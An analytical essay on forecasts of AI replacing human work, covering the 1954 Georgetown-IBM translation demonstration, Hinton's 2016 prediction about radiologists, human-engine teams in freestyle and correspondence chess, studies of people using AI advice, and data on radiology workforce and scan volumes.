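On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English a few seconds later. The *New York Times* reported it on its front page. Léon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown University, already knew the profession, having been Eisenhower's personal interpreter and set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials.

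Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machine translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages. But he added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, according to *Electronic Translation (1954)*, a report in the Journal of the Franklin Institute. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a machine designed specially for translation in three to five years, according to a press report that Hutchins (1994) reprinted.

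*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a computer that translated Russian using a dictionary of 250 stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents, and six rules for choosing between the equivalents and ordering the words. Each dictionary entry carried numerical codes. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle, so its code made the computer check the code of the ending that followed. The ending "-a" produced "angle" and "-ya" produced "coal".

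The method worked because the Georgetown linguists had chosen the sentences. They included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes." Hutchins thinks the program could have handled more sentences of that kind with a bigger dictionary. He thinks the linguists wrote the codes for the other twenty or so sentences specially for the occasion, and those were the ones journalists liked best.

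A year later Dostert claimed that the experiment had produced authentic, clear translation and had shown that people did not need to edit the text before or after the machine translated it. The experiment, with six rules and sixty sentences, was too small to support those claims. He also estimated that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general. In 1956 Georgetown got money for a full-scale project from the Central Intelligence Agency through the National Science Foundation. The researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

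The demonstration attracted that money, which Hutchins thinks was probably Dostert's main aim. It also set a standard that later systems could not meet. ALPAC, the committee whose 1966 report ended most American funding, pointed out that the 1954 output had needed no editing, while later Georgetown output did. The comparison was unfair because the 1954 sentences had been chosen for a demonstration.

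Dostert's forecast had machines translating in important fields by 1959, but neural translation came into general use in 2016. He was more accurate about what machines would eventually be able to do. The *New York Herald Tribune* reported him as saying that a machine would one day translate a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and went home to do housework, choosing the right meaning of "taxi" and "apron". This is the same kind of problem as Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, and if the newspaper quoted him correctly, Dostert was right that machines would solve it.

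Forecasters in translation had no trend to extrapolate, because they had only the Georgetown program's single success on an easy test, made up of sentences its makers had picked. A chess program in 1982, by contrast, had faced opponents who were trying to beat it.

### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, would do better than radiologists. He added that it might take ten, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already". One account of his words, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions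 by Hinton?*, includes his reason, that a program can get a lot more experience than a person.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that the two other prominent researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object. Gans himself found the argument compelling. In *Premature Autopsy*, Robert Wachter likens the remark to Warren Buffett announcing that he was betting against radiology shares.

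Langlotz lists other forecasts from the same year as Hinton's, including one in The Economist by the founder of Google's deep learning project, who expected AI to replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants. An article in the New England Journal of Medicine more carefully predicted that machine learning would "displace much of the work" of radiologists, which could happen without any radiologist losing a job.

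Hinton reasoned that machines would read images better than radiologists, that hospitals would then not need radiologists, and that medicine should therefore stop training them. Gans separates the forecast about reading images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training, which was not. The advice follows from the forecast only if reading images is what hospitals need radiologists for, and Hinton barely argued for that.

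His forecast about reading images was partly right. At the end of the first five years, *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) tested an AI system on part of the examination that British radiologists must pass, in which candidates have 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and must get 27 right. The system passed two of ten mock papers, even when the images it could not interpret were excluded, while the average radiologist passed four. By the end of the full ten years, in November 2026, Knowable Magazine had written that radiologists had an AI colleague that "matches or exceeds their performance". That is true of many particular findings, but Charles Kahn, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in 2025 that most of these tools look for one thing, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there.

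Hinton's claim that hospitals would not need radiologists has been wrong so far. The number of American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in the ten years since he made it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists (2026)*, an interview from June, Hinton traces the claim to a former student with a medical degree who did not particularly like people and took a job just interpreting scans. "He was my model for radiologist," Hinton says.

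The advice to stop training radiologists was sound only if both of the other claims came true on time. Someone who started medical school in 2016 would finish specialist training in 2026 or 2027, at the end of Hinton's range. If Hinton had been certain of those claims, it would have been reasonable to warn that student off. But wrongly stopping training would be worse than wrongly continuing it, because replacing the missing doctors would take a decade, while radiologists replaced by machines would have to change specialty. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, so five years without trainees would have left a gap of perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 radiologists. The trainee in The New Republic, who was in college when Hinton spoke, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

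Hinton has revised his forecast several times. In 2023 he predicted that machines would take another ten or fifteen years to match radiologists, which would put the date between 2033 and 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports him as saying that he had been off by a factor of about three, which would put the date at 2031. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to do most of the interpreting.

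The claim that Hinton meant only image analysis is hard to accept, because someone who thought radiologists had plenty of other work would not tell hospitals to stop training them. In a 2026 interview he gave a more convincing explanation, that he did not know enough about what radiologists do, and described the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital". He told Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, that he had said it at a hospital and that it "did not go down too well", but a video shows him also saying it on stage at a conference in Toronto.

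By June 2026 his view had hardened again. He expected AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted in "a few very tricky cases" and otherwise talking to patients about treatment. He said his first forecast had failed partly because cheaper reading leads to more scans. But if AI reads nearly all scans alone, doubling their number would add very little work for radiologists, who would have to rely on the rest of the job. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, Hinton said, "I don't know for sure."

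## Whether a person still improves on a stronger machine

Once a machine reads scans better than a radiologist, Hinton expects it to do nearly all the reading alone, while Langlotz expects a radiologist working with the machine to do better than either alone. Chess machines have been stronger than human players for about twenty years, and since 1998 some players have entered contests in which they may consult a machine during the game.

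### Kasparov's better process

A year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each man using a PC running chess software. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Both players could now check their ideas for tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's better calculation no longer gave him an advantage. He had hoped to produce the best chess ever played, but the games were far from perfect, partly because neither player had much time to consult the machine.

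In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament of *freestyle chess*, in which any mix of people and engines could play as a team. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Several groups of grandmasters entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 should score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

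Kasparov thought they won because they were good at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

Other evidence suggests that skill at chess and skill at running chess programs are different things. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that Krakowski, Luger and Raisch found no correspondence between players' results in ordinary tournaments and the same players' results in freestyle events.

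It is harder to establish from a tournament that a team beats the machine alone. Cramton and Stephen had three computers, and nobody knows how those computers would have done without them. Sometimes the machine did very well by itself. The German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele and a sponsor in Abu Dhabi, the PAL Group, held eight freestyle events between 2005 and 2008. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that the engine Rybka, playing without human help on 32 processors under the name Mission Control, came first in the qualifier for the sixth. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a centaur team led by Vas Rajlich, who had written Rybka, won the final. Three more centaurs finished half a point behind. Rajlich's wife Iweta, an International Master, had prepared the opening that brought the team much of its success.

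### Grading the moves

A chess game produces one result, which luck often affects. Kenneth Regan, a University at Buffalo computer scientist who also develops methods for catching players who cheat with engines, grades every move instead.

Regan uses a strong engine to evaluate each position to a fixed depth and value every reasonable move in hundredths of a pawn. A statistical model then estimates how often a player of a given skill would choose each move. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) describes skill with two numbers, one for sensitivity to differences between moves and one for consistency, and fits them to tournament games by people with known Elo ratings. To rate a new set of games, Regan finds the pair of numbers that best fits the moves. He then calculates how a player with those numbers would score on a fixed test of 8,316 positions and converts that score to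 an Elo rating, as *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess* (Regan, 2014) explains. The rating does not use the players' results.

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, applied this to the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth freestyle events. They compared these with games that seven of the strongest engines of 2007 and 2008 played against each other without human help, and with an engine competition in late 2013. They graded all three sets with Rybka 3, which came out in August 2008, after the freestyle finals.

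| Games | Number | Rating from all moves | Rating from moves up to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 84 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 129 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 90 | 3083 | 3096 |

Counting all moves, the teams were rated 121 points higher than the engines of their own time, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 67 out of 100. But the engines' games went on much longer. About a quarter of their moves came after move 60, against 8 per cent for the teams, and those late moves lowered the engines' rating. Without them, the gap shrinks to 56 points, or an expected score of 58 out of 100, and the evidence for it is weaker but still fairly good. The engines also had the longer time limit, which should have helped them.

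By 2013 the newest engines played alone at about the level the best teams had reached five years earlier. Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage over engines had not lasted.

Many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so Rybka 3 may have favoured their moves. Regan therefore regraded all eight events with a different engine, Stockfish 4, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He had 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines from the same years, so if there were no difference, each side should have taken about half of the top places. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half when he ranked them by average error size.

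The second grading is worse for the centaurs than it may look, because the ranking they won probably favoured them. Regan and colleagues found that people steered their games into positions with fewer sensible moves, where the grader's first choice is easier to match. By their estimate, a player rated 3050 would match it on 65 per cent of the moves in the freestyle finals and 59.5 per cent in the engines' games. But the second grading covers every team that entered, including poor ones. The best human-machine teams of 2007 and 2008 were probably better than the best engines alone, but an ordinary team may well have been no better.

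Stockfish spent at most about 20 seconds on a move, far less time than the players had taken, so some of the moves it graded were better than its own. Regan compares it to a net with holes larger than most particles, which can still show which of two bodies of water contains more particles.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

After 2008 there were no freestyle events of similar standing until February 2014, when the website InfinityChess invited 30 players to a tournament with a $20,000 prize fund. Each player had 90 minutes per game, plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, players chose whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. Sixteen always played as centaurs, two always let engines play alone, and the rest did both.

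After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of their 96 games against lone engines, according to Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. They had scored 56 per cent of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 rating points. If each of the 37 decisive games had been a coin toss, the centaurs would have won 24 or more about one time in twenty.

They had also been lucky with the colours, playing White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, which would average about 54 per cent with an even split of colours. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel, who directed the tournament, concluded that their advantage came mainly from preparing openings and almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening.

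*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reported that Anson Williams of England and his helpers won the tournament with 20½ points out of 29. Two players in Abu Dhabi used a private engine on very powerful hardware. In 30 games against it, centaurs won four, lost four and drew the rest, so their whole lead came from games against other engines, mostly the free program Stockfish. A preliminary analysis by Regan and colleagues found that, unlike in 2008, the centaurs in this tournament may not have played better moves than current engines alone.

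One game between two centaurs shows what people could still contribute and why they often failed to. In the ninth round, Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check on move 34, but several engines rated the check as a draw. He moved a rook instead and got an equal ending. While Günes was still thinking, his opponent, William Fuller, saw from his own copy of the engine Komodo that the check was strong. Nickel later ran several engines on the position. Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning move, Rybka 4 five and Komodo about seven, while Houdini took 80 minutes to give the check even a slight preference. A player who noticed that the engines disagreed and let them analyse the position longer could have won. Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move and, in Nickel's view, trusted his engines too much.

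Shortly before that tournament, the economist Tyler Cowen listed the ways a person can help an engine in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). A person can direct its search, manage its time, set traps for an opponent's program, and notice where several programs disagree. Cowen expected the first three to become harder as programs improved. He thought it would also become harder to know which program to trust when they disagreed, because the new ones lacked the obvious weaknesses of the old ones.

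People stopped improving on the machine in fast games first. Cowen wrote in 2013 that they had for some time added nothing in games lasting a minute or less. Some commentators thought people had just stopped adding anything in 90-minute games but could still help when they had a day for each move. If they were right, people stopped helping in games of normal length around 2013 or 2014, some sixteen years after Deep Blue's win. Cowen imagined the same thing happening to someone who helps a program read medical scans. The person usefully corrects the program for thirteen years, with a little more difficulty each year, and then one day can no longer help.

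Five years later, AlphaZero appeared, a program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself. Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) answered yes, for now. Cowen thought people might have a role again once there were several programs of that strength to compare.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players send each other their moves and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, allows engines. This makes correspondence chess the most favourable test for the centaur, because the person has the time that freestyle players lacked.

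Before engines were useful, the best correspondence players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, which finished in 1968, with twelve more wins than losses and a lead of three points. ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament* reported that only about 13 per cent of the games in the 28th final, which ended in 2016, had a winner. Leonardo Ljubičić of Croatia won that final with four wins and twelve draws. He told an interviewer that a player with enough time, patience and composure can "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (The Washington Times, 2016).

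The next finals went as follows.

| Final | Dates | Games with a winner | The title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28th | 2013–16 | About 13 per cent | Ljubičić won outright |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 17 of 136 | Four players tied; Jon Edwards won on tie-break |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 10 of 136 | Ten players shared it |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | None in the first 54 per cent of games | Undecided |

The 32nd final had 17 decisive games and looks about as lively as the 28th, but one player lost 13 of them, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum post on Chess.com. Four of the 120 games that did not involve him were decisive. The tie-break gives more credit for beating opponents who did well. All four leaders had beaten the player in last place and one other opponent. Edwards's other defeated opponent finished with 8 points, while those of his three rivals finished with 7½, so Edwards won the title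 by 68.25 to 68. Edwards, an American, has said that one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

Nobody won a game through play in the 33rd final. All ten wins went to opponents of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the tournament (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Those ten shared the title, and the six whose games with Dronov ended in draws finished half a point behind. The federation could not find the usual 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, so it started with 15. All the games finished by Tani's next report (2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*) were draws.

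Officials and players have worried about the number of draws in correspondence chess for years. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) described draw rates of 80 to 90 per cent, and by then a leading grandmaster had already proposed giving different scores for different kinds of draw. The federation discussed a new tie-break at its 2023 congress.

A draw rate near 100 per cent has two possible explanations. The engines may now be so good that nobody who follows one sensibly can lose, or the finalists may all be equally skilled at improving on their engines, so that their contributions cancel out. Edwards favours the second. He writes that people who think they could hold a correspondence master to a draw by running Stockfish on a laptop are living in a fantasy, and adds, "Were it so simple, let them prove it." That would be a good experiment, and he is right that we cannot infer the result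 from the draw rate alone. But if chess is a draw with best play, even a very good human partner can only prevent losses, and strong engines rarely lose.

Edwards (2023) describes his method in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*. His two servers can together examine nearly 100 million positions a second. He chooses openings that lead to fixed pawn structures, where the pawns block each other and a plan can take dozens of moves, because engines are weakest there. He studies grandmaster games with the same structure and makes a plan. He tests his ideas with the engines, but when they rate several moves almost equally, he does not simply play the one they rank highest.

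His best example comes from a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards moved a bishop to a square that seemed to lose a knight, and engines rejected the move even after days of analysis. But an engine started from the position a few moves later found that White could win by sacrificing the bishop for a pawn next to the black king. Edwards knew to look there because he had written a book about that sacrifice. This fits badly with the idea that a centaur only needs to be good with computers. Cramton and Stephen won by knowing how to query their machines, but Edwards also needed to know chess to see which line to check.

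Edwards says that Russian players finished near the bottom of the team Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept powerful computers from them. If he is right, that is evidence that the results of a player working with a computer depend heavily on the computer. But three of the ten players who shared the 33rd title were Russian, so they must have had enough computing power to draw.

His second article from 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, is much gloomier. He writes that the Lobanov game belongs to an exciting period before engines based on neural networks, and that everything has changed since. In his example from the world final, he wanted to provoke Sergey Osipov, playing Black, into pushing one pawn three squares forward. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to move one square. He thought he could force the next push, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without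 a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. Edwards now thinks such slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

### When a weaker partner helps

Shoresh and Loewenstein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied the centaur, a team of a human and a machine, without using any people. They used the program Maia in place of the human. Maia was trained only on human games to play the moves a person would, and it plays at a rating of about 1900, the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, which learned by playing against itself and has a very different style. Neither program could search ahead. If the two agreed on a move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

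In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Alone, Maia scored 40 per cent against Stockfish and Leela 35 per cent, and a manager that chose at random scored somewhere between them. Better managers raised the score:

- A second copy of Stockfish, which judged the two moves on their merits, scored 48 per cent when it looked one half-move ahead and about 50 per cent at best when it looked further.
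- A manager trained only on the results of games, which could see the position but not the two moves, scored 54 per cent.
- An "oracle", which played out both moves against the actual opponent and picked the one that led to a better result, scored 80 per cent.

The second Stockfish would have scored 94 per cent playing for itself at its deepest setting, yet it was a worse manager than a program that had never been taught to play chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect the "curse of knowledge", in which Stockfish judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, rather than Maia and Leela. The trained manager had learned where each partner could be trusted. It had also picked up some chess, since it gave more attention to pieces under attack. A manager with no knowledge of the game would therefore probably have failed.

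They then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela. Stockfish and the trained manager both still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the two stronger ones. The oracle still made large gains while rarely choosing Maia's move, so the gains came from a few important decisions that the other managers could not identify. The oracle's scores somewhat overstate what a real team could achieve, because no real team can try both moves against its opponent and take back the worse one.

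Their result does not depend on chess. Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 900 right and the person 800, and their mistakes are independent of each other:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

The person and the machine disagree on 260 questions, and the machine is right on 180 of them, so the team beats the machine only if the person settles more than 180 correctly. Settling all 260 correctly would bring the team to 980, well above the machine, even though the person is worse at the task. Settling them by coin toss would average 850. A person who also made all of the machine's mistakes would add nothing, as with Langlotz's lung nodules.

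Let m be the share of questions the machine gets right, a the share only the person gets right, and b the share only the machine gets right. If the person overrules the machine on a fraction r of the questions only the person gets right, and on a fraction w of those only the machine gets right, the team's score is m + ar − bw. The team beats the machine only if ar is greater than bw.

Improving the machine makes this condition harder to meet even if the person gets no worse. Suppose the person correctly overrules three-quarters of the machine's mistakes that they could have spotted, and wrongly overrules it in one-sixth of the cases where they disagree and the machine is right:

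| | Machine right on 900 | Machine right on 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right | 80 | 8 |
| Only the machine is right | 180 | 198 |
| Mistakes the person corrects | 60 | 6 |
| Right answers the person spoils | 30 | 33 |
| Team's score | 930 | 963 |

The person adds 30 correct answers to the weaker machine's total but, judging equally well, takes 27 away from the stronger machine's. The team still does better than it did with the weaker machine, and far better than the person alone, so the person could easily believe that the partnership was working.

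### People with AI advice

In experiments outside chess, people usually fail to improve on a stronger machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. This is the expected result when people are fairly poor at telling which of the AI's answers to reject.

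The results varied a lot around the average. The losses came in tasks where people chose between options, such as classifying images. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as writing text, but only about a tenth of the comparisons were of this kind. Hardly any of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work. In most, the person looked at the AI's answer and then decided, a cruder process than Edwards's or even Cramton and Stephen's. The meta-analysis therefore does not rule out Kasparov's claim that a better process would help.

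*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with a newer kind of AI. The researchers gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its instructions carefully, while the doctors had no training in using it, so training might have closed some of the gap.

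The most detailed evidence on why experts gain so little comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of abnormalities. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined judgement of a panel of expert radiologists.

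The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet on average its estimates did not improve their readings. The estimates helped when the AI was confident and made readings worse when it was uncertain. Radiologists also took longer over a scan when they had the estimates. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their readings.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had examined, so they became too confident when the AI agreed with them. A radiologist who made neither mistake would have gained from the AI.

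Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually send a scan either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. Some breast-screening trials divide the work in a similar way. The AI would be a competitor for the scans it read alone, because nobody would be paying a radiologist to read them.

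## Why radiologists' work grew after machines could read images

If hospitals followed Agarwal and colleagues' advice to send each scan to either an AI or a radiologist, radiologists would have fewer scans to read. Whether they would have less work overall also depends on what other work hospitals need from them and how many scans doctors order. Economists who study automation usually treat the machine's skill as only one factor in how much work remains for people.

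Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies the labour market for doctors, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a complex job consists of many tasks. If a machine takes over one or two of them, he argued, the doctor spends more time on the rest, and the job survives until AI can do all of it. He gave the example of accountants, whom people expected spreadsheets to replace in the 1990s but who moved into advisory work instead.

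The accounting precedent is less reassuring than it sounds. Accountants may have moved up, but the number of accounting clerks fell by about a third, according to Autor and Thompson's figures. Herpfer's argument also holds only if somebody pays for the extra time radiologists spend on other tasks. A hospital will not buy twice as many consultations just because its radiologists have more time. If demand for those other tasks does not grow, the number of radiologists depends on the number of scans.

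### Scans and minutes

The time radiologists spend reading equals the number of scans multiplied by the time spent on each. Suppose a department reads 1,200 scans a month at ten minutes each, which takes 200 hours. If AI cuts the time per scan by a third, the same scans take about 133 hours. The department would need 1,800 scans a month, 50% more, to fill 200 hours.

Cheaper reading may bring in some of those extra scans. If the price of a scan falls in proportion to the reading time, to two-thirds of what it was, the number of scans grows by a factor of (2/3)^(−e), where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each scan takes two-thirds of the time, so total reading hours change by a factor of (2/3) × (2/3)^(−e) = (2/3)^(1−e).

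| Price elasticity (e) | Scans | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 per cent more | 18 per cent fewer |
| 1 | 50 per cent more | No change |
| 1.5 | 84 per cent more | 22 per cent more |

The assumption about price overstates how much work radiologists would have. A scan also needs a scanner, a technologist and a building, so its price falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of reading it. If reading made up a third of the price, cutting its cost by a third would make the scan only 11 per cent cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the number of scans would rise by 19 per cent and hours of reading would fall by 20 per cent.

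Patients seldom pay for their own scans, and the wait for a result can matter more to them and their doctors than the price. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, tests this against the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital got through 27 per cent more plain X-rays and 98 per cent more CT scans in the same time. In the United States, the median wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. No radiologists lost their jobs, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Whole-body CT, previously kept for exceptional trauma cases, became a common choice.

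Mousa attributes this growth to elastic demand. That is plausible, but scanners also became faster in those years, and some of the new scans would have happened anyway. The productivity figures come from one Canadian hospital and the scan volumes from American insurance records, so nobody can combine them to calculate an elasticity.

### More radiologists and more scans

There are more radiologists in the United States and Britain now than when Hinton advised medicine to stop training them. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports the number of American radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* gives the British figures, and its *Clinical radiology UK workforce census 2015 report* (2016) gives the baseline. Every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS) answered both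 surveys. For American pay, Health Imaging's *2016 compensation report* and Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* both report an annual survey by Medscape, a medical news site. Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* reports how long Medicare patients waited for their scans to be read.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
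|---|---|---|---|---|
| American radiologists | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | +17% | Imaging Technology News |
| British consultants, full-time equivalent | 3,125 (2015) | 4,396 (2025) | +41% | Royal College of Radiologists |
| Average American pay | $375,000 (2016 report) | $571,000 (2025) | +52% | Health Imaging; Radiology Business |
| Average wait for a reading, American Medicare patients | 2.2 hours (2014) | 4.6 hours (2023) | +113% | Becker's Hospital Review |

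The number of American radiologists has grown roughly in line with the population. *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports between 11.1 and 11.5 practising radiologists per 100,000 people from 2010 to 2025. The share leaving the workforce each year also rose, from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. Most of that increase came before the pandemic.

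Some of the rise in radiologists' pay is inflation, and doctors in general also earn more, but radiologists' pay has grown faster. AuntMinnie's *Average radiologist salary tops $400K* gives Medscape's averages for 2018 as $401,000 for radiologists and $299,000 for all doctors, a gap of 34 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Physician compensation up 3% in 2025, but not all specialties saw raises* puts the 2025 average for all doctors at $386,000, and by then the gap had widened to 48 per cent. Medscape's latest survey included only about 177 radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that a larger survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, found a raise of 6.6 per cent for 2025, compared with Medscape's 9 per cent.

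Comparisons of pay over time need to use a single survey. AuntMinnie reported a median of $490,399 for 2016 from the American Medical Group Association, far above Medscape's average for about the same time. Medscape's own figures show a 52 per cent rise by 2025, but measuring from the Association's median to Medscape's 2025 figure would give a rise of only 16 per cent.

The number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists. Between 2020 and 2025, CT, MRI and other complex scans in England increased by 5.9 per cent a year and the number of British consultants by 3.9 per cent, or roughly 33 and 21 per cent over the five years. In the United States, case loads rose by about 31 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives 25 per cent for the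 same period, citing the same journal.

The Royal College attributes the growth to an ageing population, new screening programmes, clinical guidelines that call for more scans, and more risk-averse doctors, none of which has much to do with AI. CT scans ordered in English emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although the number of patients per head of population stayed about the same. The college suspects that some of these scans replace a clinical examination or a senior doctor's opinion.

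Many radiology posts also stayed vacant. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Staffing crisis deepens in U.K., RCR says*, 9 per cent of British consultant posts were vacant in 2015 and about one in ten in 2016, when 61 per cent of the vacant posts had been open for a year or more. In 2020 the Royal College of Radiologists counted 433 vacancies, again one post in ten. American employers had 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. In a survey reported in AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey*, 67 per cent of radiologists said that their practices were understaffed.

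The college now prefers the term "shortfall", which it puts at 32 per cent, or 2,313 consultants. This is its estimate of how many more doctors safe care requires, and it campaigns for more posts. The figure doesn't measure how many doctors hospitals are trying to hire, and 38 per cent of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025. Hospitals' spending is better evidence of demand. They paid £362 million that year for outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to read scans, enough for about 3,000 full-time salaries.

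American waiting times also grew by another third in 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*. If machines were taking over much of the reading, waits should have become shorter.

### How much of the job is reading

British consultant radiologists spend 48 per cent of their time reading scans and writing reports, 31 per cent alone and 17 per cent with trainees. Meetings with other specialists about patients take another 16 per cent. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that staff radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images.

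If reading takes 48 per cent of a radiologist's time and the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans, cutting reading time by a third saves 16 per cent of the working day. It would then take 19 per cent more scans to fill the day again. If AI did all the reading, radiologists would need 92 per cent more scans to stay as busy. So their other duties protect them well when AI speeds up reading, but much less when it does all the reading.

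The average consultant spent about four hours a week in meetings about patients in 2015 and 6.4 hours in 2025, a rise of 60 per cent. This supports Herpfer's view that the other tasks expand, though the extra hours did not come from time saved by AI. The college reports that consultants' time for teaching, research and improving the service shrank over the same decade.

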